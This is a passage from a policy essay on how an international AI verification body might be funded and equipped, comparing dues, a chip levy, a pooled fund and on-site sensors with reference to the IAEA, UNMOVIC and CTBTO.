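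Rivalry between the United States and China might help, however, because both could examine a device before either allowed it into a data centre, and each would have a reason to look for tricks by the other. The two countries might also verify an agreement themselves, without a separate body. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify arms limits with their own satellites and intelligence, partly because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. This would leave no inspectorate for donors to pressure, but smaller countries would have to take the two powers' word for what they found.

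### Ways to pay for a new body

Each way of funding or equipping a new body would remove a different kind of dependence.

| Arrangement | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed dues | Donors choosing which work to fund | Large members that pay late, and suppliers of technology |
| A levy on chips or computing | Governments' yearly decisions on what to pay | Whoever collects the levy, and the size of the industry |
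| A pooled fund without earmarks | Donors choosing projects within the fund | The largest donors' decision whether to give |
| Sensors run for the body | Suppliers choosing which data to share | States that host the sensors, and the companies that make them |

Dues are the best way to pay an AI verification body's inspectors, because no single government chooses what the money is spent on. The body would need protection against late payment, which left the IAEA short of cash in 2026. If its annual budget were $200 million and one member owed a quarter of it, a $50 million reserve would cover that member's dues for a year. The founders could collect the reserve at the start, when governments are presumably most enthusiastic.

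A levy would work somewhat like the share of Iraqi oil revenue that paid for UNMOVIC. Epoch AI attributes about $26 billion of the cost of each gigawatt to servers and networks. If companies installed five gigawatts in a year, a levy of 0.2 percent on that equipment would raise $260 million, more than the IAEA's members pay for safeguards. The companies could easily afford this, but the body's income would grow with the industry it was supposed to restrain. If an agreement halved the number of new chips, it would also halve the revenue from the levy, just when some companies had more reason to cheat.

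The money would be easiest to collect at the few factories that make advanced chips, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and China claims it as its own territory, so such an arrangement would be awkward for a UN body. Each government could instead collect the money from its own companies and pass it on, but it could then withhold the money, as it can with dues.

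In a pooled fund, donors would give money and the body would decide how to spend it. A government could not pay for a tool aimed at a rival while refusing to fund one that might expose its own companies, though it could still threaten to give nothing. Limiting each donor to 20 percent of the fund would guarantee an effective number of at least five donors, but it might also make the fund much smaller. Suppose one country offers $64 million and the others together offer $36 million. Under the limit, the fund could accept only $9 million from the largest donor, for a total of $45 million instead of $100 million.

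The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, is a working example of the fourth arrangement. It watches for nuclear explosions, although its treaty has not entered into force. Its planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, the sea or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. Institutions in the host countries generally operate the stations to a common standard, and dues cover most of the cost. The data go to Vienna, and every member state can get the raw measurements and the analysis.

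This gives the CTBTO an independence that the IAEA lacks with satellite images. No single government chooses which measurements the organisation receives, and any member can check its conclusions. But countries that host stations can interrupt the data. Several Russian stations stopped transmitting for a time in August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site.

The CTBTO can partly make up for a station that stops sending data, because vibrations from a large explosion also reach stations in other countries. A computation leaves no such trace, so an AI verification body would have to put sensors inside a data centre, on the territory of the state it was inspecting, to learn what the data centre was doing. If that state switched off a power meter, no meter in a neighbouring country could replace it. The treaty could treat the missing data as a violation unless the state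 let inspectors in within, say, two days. The body could also buy its own satellite to photograph the outside of the building, though it would still need a country to license the satellite.

Members could also share less of the data than the CTBTO does. Seismic readings rarely reveal trade secrets, but detailed records from inside a data centre might help a competitor copy a model. States would probably insist that the body keep such records confidential. Outsiders would then be less able to check its findings, and the suspicion that weakens the IAEA's reports could also weaken this body's findings.

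Better funding and its own sensors would not give the body another source of advanced chips or leading models. The treaty that creates the body could solve part of this problem by requiring companies above a certain size to sell it computing power, and to give it access to their best models, on the terms they offer their largest customers. Governments with IAEA support programmes, by contrast, may refuse any request. The body could then report a company's refusal as a breach, although the company would still know more than the body about what it had supplied.
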